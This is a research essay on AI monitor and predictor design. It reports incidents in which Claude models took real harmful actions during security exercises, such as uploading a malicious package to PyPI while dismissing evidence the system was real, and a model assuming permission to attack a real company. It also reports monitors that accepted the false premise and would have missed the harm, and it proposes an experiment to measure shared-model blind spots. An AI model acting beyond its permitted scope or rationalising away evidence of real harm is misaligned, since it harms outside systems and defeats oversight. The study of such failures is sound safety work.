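Even unrelated models can share a mistake if they read the same false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described the internet as simulated and explained away signs that it was real.

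A predictor given the same instructions would probably have forecast a harmless upload to a simulated repository. This is an inference from the incidents, and it applies as much to another company's predictor as to a copy of Claude. Anthropic's tests of its monitors support it, since monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

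Yeadon and colleagues produced a similar effect in a controlled experiment. They gave seven models 82 physics solutions that each contained an error and ended in a wrong answer, and asked the models to find the error. When told falsely that the wrong answer was known to be correct, the models flagged the solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no reference answer. The effect went in the same direction for all seven models, even though the prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound.

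Removing the false context can help even if the base model stays the same. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output from the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real system. The instances classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its reasoning steps. For an internal research model in another incident, the figures were 66% and 31%.

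The 78-point gap exaggerates the benefit, because the fresh instances had to answer whether the system was real, while the original Mythos 5 instance took no position on this in 27% of its steps. A useful check would also have to recognize simulated systems as simulated, or it would stop every legitimate exercise. Still, the comparison suggests that a fresh copy with the raw evidence could be a better check than an unrelated model reading the planner's account.

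In Song's experiment, Claude's $F_1$ was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the text, which is not a significant difference. That conversation contained no planted false premise, so there may have been little for a new session to remove.

Correcting the premise doesn't always change what the planner does. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added strong signs that the system was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. It abandoned the original plan every time only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Even a perfect forecast of the damage would not have corrected that assumption,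 because it was about permission.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use harmful actions that planners actually propose, and would separate the effect of sharing a base model from the effects of the predictor's skill and of shared context.

1. Researchers take two models with different base models from each of two companies, and call them A1, A2, B1 and B2. Each works as a planner on the same tasks, in disposable copies of real systems, with no predictor. The researchers run every proposed action in a fresh copy, and people who know the owner's rules label it harmful or harmless.
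2. Each of the four models then acts as a predictor for every planner's proposals, in a fresh session with the same rules and raw evidence. A1 checking A1 is a same-base pair, A1 checking A2 a same-family pair, and A1 checking B1 an unrelated pair.
3. The researchers set each predictor's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless proposals, say 5%. Otherwise a predictor could miss less by blocking more.
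4. They also test the predictors on harmful proposals from a planner unrelated to all four, and compare predictors that do about equally well there. This matches them for skill.

Matching will never be perfect, but having every model check every planner allows a further correction. Let $m_{XY}$ be the share of planner $Y$'s harmful proposals that predictor $X$ misses. For two unrelated models $A$ and $B$, the cost of sharing a base model is

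$$\tfrac12\big[(m_{AA} + m_{BB}) - (m_{AB} + m_{BA})\big].$$

Each predictor and each planner appears once on both sides of the subtraction. If predictor $A$ misses 10 points fewer than predictor $B$ on every planner's proposals, the difference cancels, as it does if planner $A$'s mistakes are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose the results were:

| Predictor | Misses planner A's harmful proposals | Misses planner B's harmful proposals |
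|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 45% | 35% |

Sharing a base model raises the miss rate by an average of $\frac12[(40+35)-(20+45)] = 5$ percentage points. A company that looked only at planner A would still conclude that the planner's own model is the better check, because predictor A misses 40% of that planner's mistakes and predictor B misses 45%. Predictor A does better there because it is more skilled overall, even though it misses only 20% of planner B's mistakes. The Qwen result of Zhao and colleagues could have the same explanation, since they changed the predictor for only one planner.

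With 300 harmful proposals from each planner, the standard error of this estimate would be at most about 3 points if the proposals were independent, which is small enough to detect a penalty of 10 points but not one of 5. If 5% of proposals are harmful, each planner would have to make about 6,000 to produce 300 harmful ones. Proposals from the same task would provide less information than the same number from different tasks, so each planner would actually need to make more.

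The researchers should also repeat the test with the planner's full history in the predictor's prompt, including some false premises such as "backup verified" or "this is a simulation". Comparing the miss rates with and without that history would separately measure how many misses the shared context adds. If most of the same-base predictor's extra misses disappeared without the history, a company could keep using the same model and change what the predictor reads. If they remained, it would need a different model, and computing $\kappa$ for each planner-predictor pair would show whether similarity on ordinary test questions helps in choosing one.
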